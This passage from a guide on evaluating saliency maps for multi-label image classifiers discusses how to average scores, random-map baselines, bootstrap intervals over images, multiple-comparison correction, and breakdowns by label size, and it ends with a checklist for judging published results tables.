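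A third option is to average the maps' scores within each image and then average over images. A crowded street scene then counts as much as a photograph of one bottle. The average over labels, recommended earlier for multi-label classifiers, remains the best main result, but the table should also include each label's score and number of maps.

Trivial maps provide a baseline for these scores. Suppose a random map scores 0.70 for "person", because people fill most of the picture, and 0.05 for "bottle". With the rescaling used earlier for localisation scores, method A's 0.80 for "person" is a third of the way from random to perfect, while method B's 0.60 for "bottle" is 58% of the way. For labels on which a random map already scores close to 1, reporting the method's score and the random map's score separately is safer.

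### How certain is the lead?

A small lead may be due to the choice of test images. The evaluator can check this with a bootstrap. In each round, they draw as many images as the test set contains, at random and with replacement. They keep all of both methods' maps for each drawn image and recalculate the difference between the methods' averages. After a thousand or more rounds, the middle 95% of the differences form an interval for the lead.

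Suppose that each map in the example comes from a different image and that the difference between A and B has a standard deviation of 0.4 across maps. A's lead of 0.015 on the average over maps has an interval from about −0.010 to 0.040, so it could easily be due to chance. B's lead of 0.125 on the average over labels has an interval from about 0.084 to 0.166, so it is clear even though it comes largely from 100 bottles.

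The evaluator should draw images and not individual maps, because maps from one photograph are not independent. If the picture is blurred, for instance, the maps for both horse and rider may suffer. With $m$ maps per image and a correlation of $\rho$ between their differences, the variance of the average over maps grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

BigEarthNet has about three labels per image. If the scores for maps of the same image have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the mean score doubles, and the correct confidence interval is 41% wider than one that treats the maps as independent.

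Comparing many methods also produces false differences by chance. Nine methods form 36 pairs, and if all nine were equally good, a 5% significance test would still find about two differences on average. Stassin and colleagues use the Holm–Bonferroni correction for their correlations, and it also works here. It compares the smallest of the 36 p-values with 0.05/36, the next with 0.05/35, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

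A bootstrap over images doesn't measure how the results vary across networks. If the claim is about a saliency method in general, the evaluator has to train several classifiers and repeat the comparison on each. Methods that use random masks, such as RISE and LIME, also need several runs with different random seeds.

### Results by label area and number of labels

An overall average can also hide when a method works. It helps to group the maps by the share of the image that the target label covers (for example under 5%, 5% to 25% and over 25%) and by the number of labels in the image (one, two or more). Both groupings should appear in one table, because labels in crowded images tend to be smaller and separate tables would mix the effects of size and label count. Each cell needs its own random map for comparison and a count of its images.

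On the satellite datasets, the best top-K intersection was 0.74 for DeepGlobe and 0.50 for BigEarthNet. This difference exaggerates how much better saliency methods work on DeepGlobe, because half of it also appears with a random map, which doesn't explain the classifier. DeepGlobe images have fewer labels on average (1.71, compared with 2.95), so a label typically covers more of the picture, and the random map scores 0.59 rather than 0.47.

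### A checklist for a published table

Quantus' *User guidelines*, written for a widely used software library of metrics, warn that its versions of the metrics may differ from the originals, because papers often leave out code or settings. They also advise including a random map as a control and never relying on a single metric. Readers can judge most tables with these questions:

1. **Settings:** Does the paper state the fill value, the order of removal, the recorded score, the scaling of the maps and the treatment of negative values?
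2. **Direction:** Is it clear whether high or low is good, and does a random map score badly?
3. **Margin:** How far is the best method ahead of the best trivial map, and not only of the second-best method?
4. **Overlap:** Do several columns measure nearly the same thing?
5. **Average:** Does each map, each label or each image count equally, and would another choice change the winner?
6. **Uncertainty:** Is there an interval for the *difference* between methods, based on resampling images?
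7. **Breakdown:** Does the lead hold for small labels and for images with several labels?
8. **Claim:** Does the text claim only the property that the metric tests, for the classifiers and images in the study?
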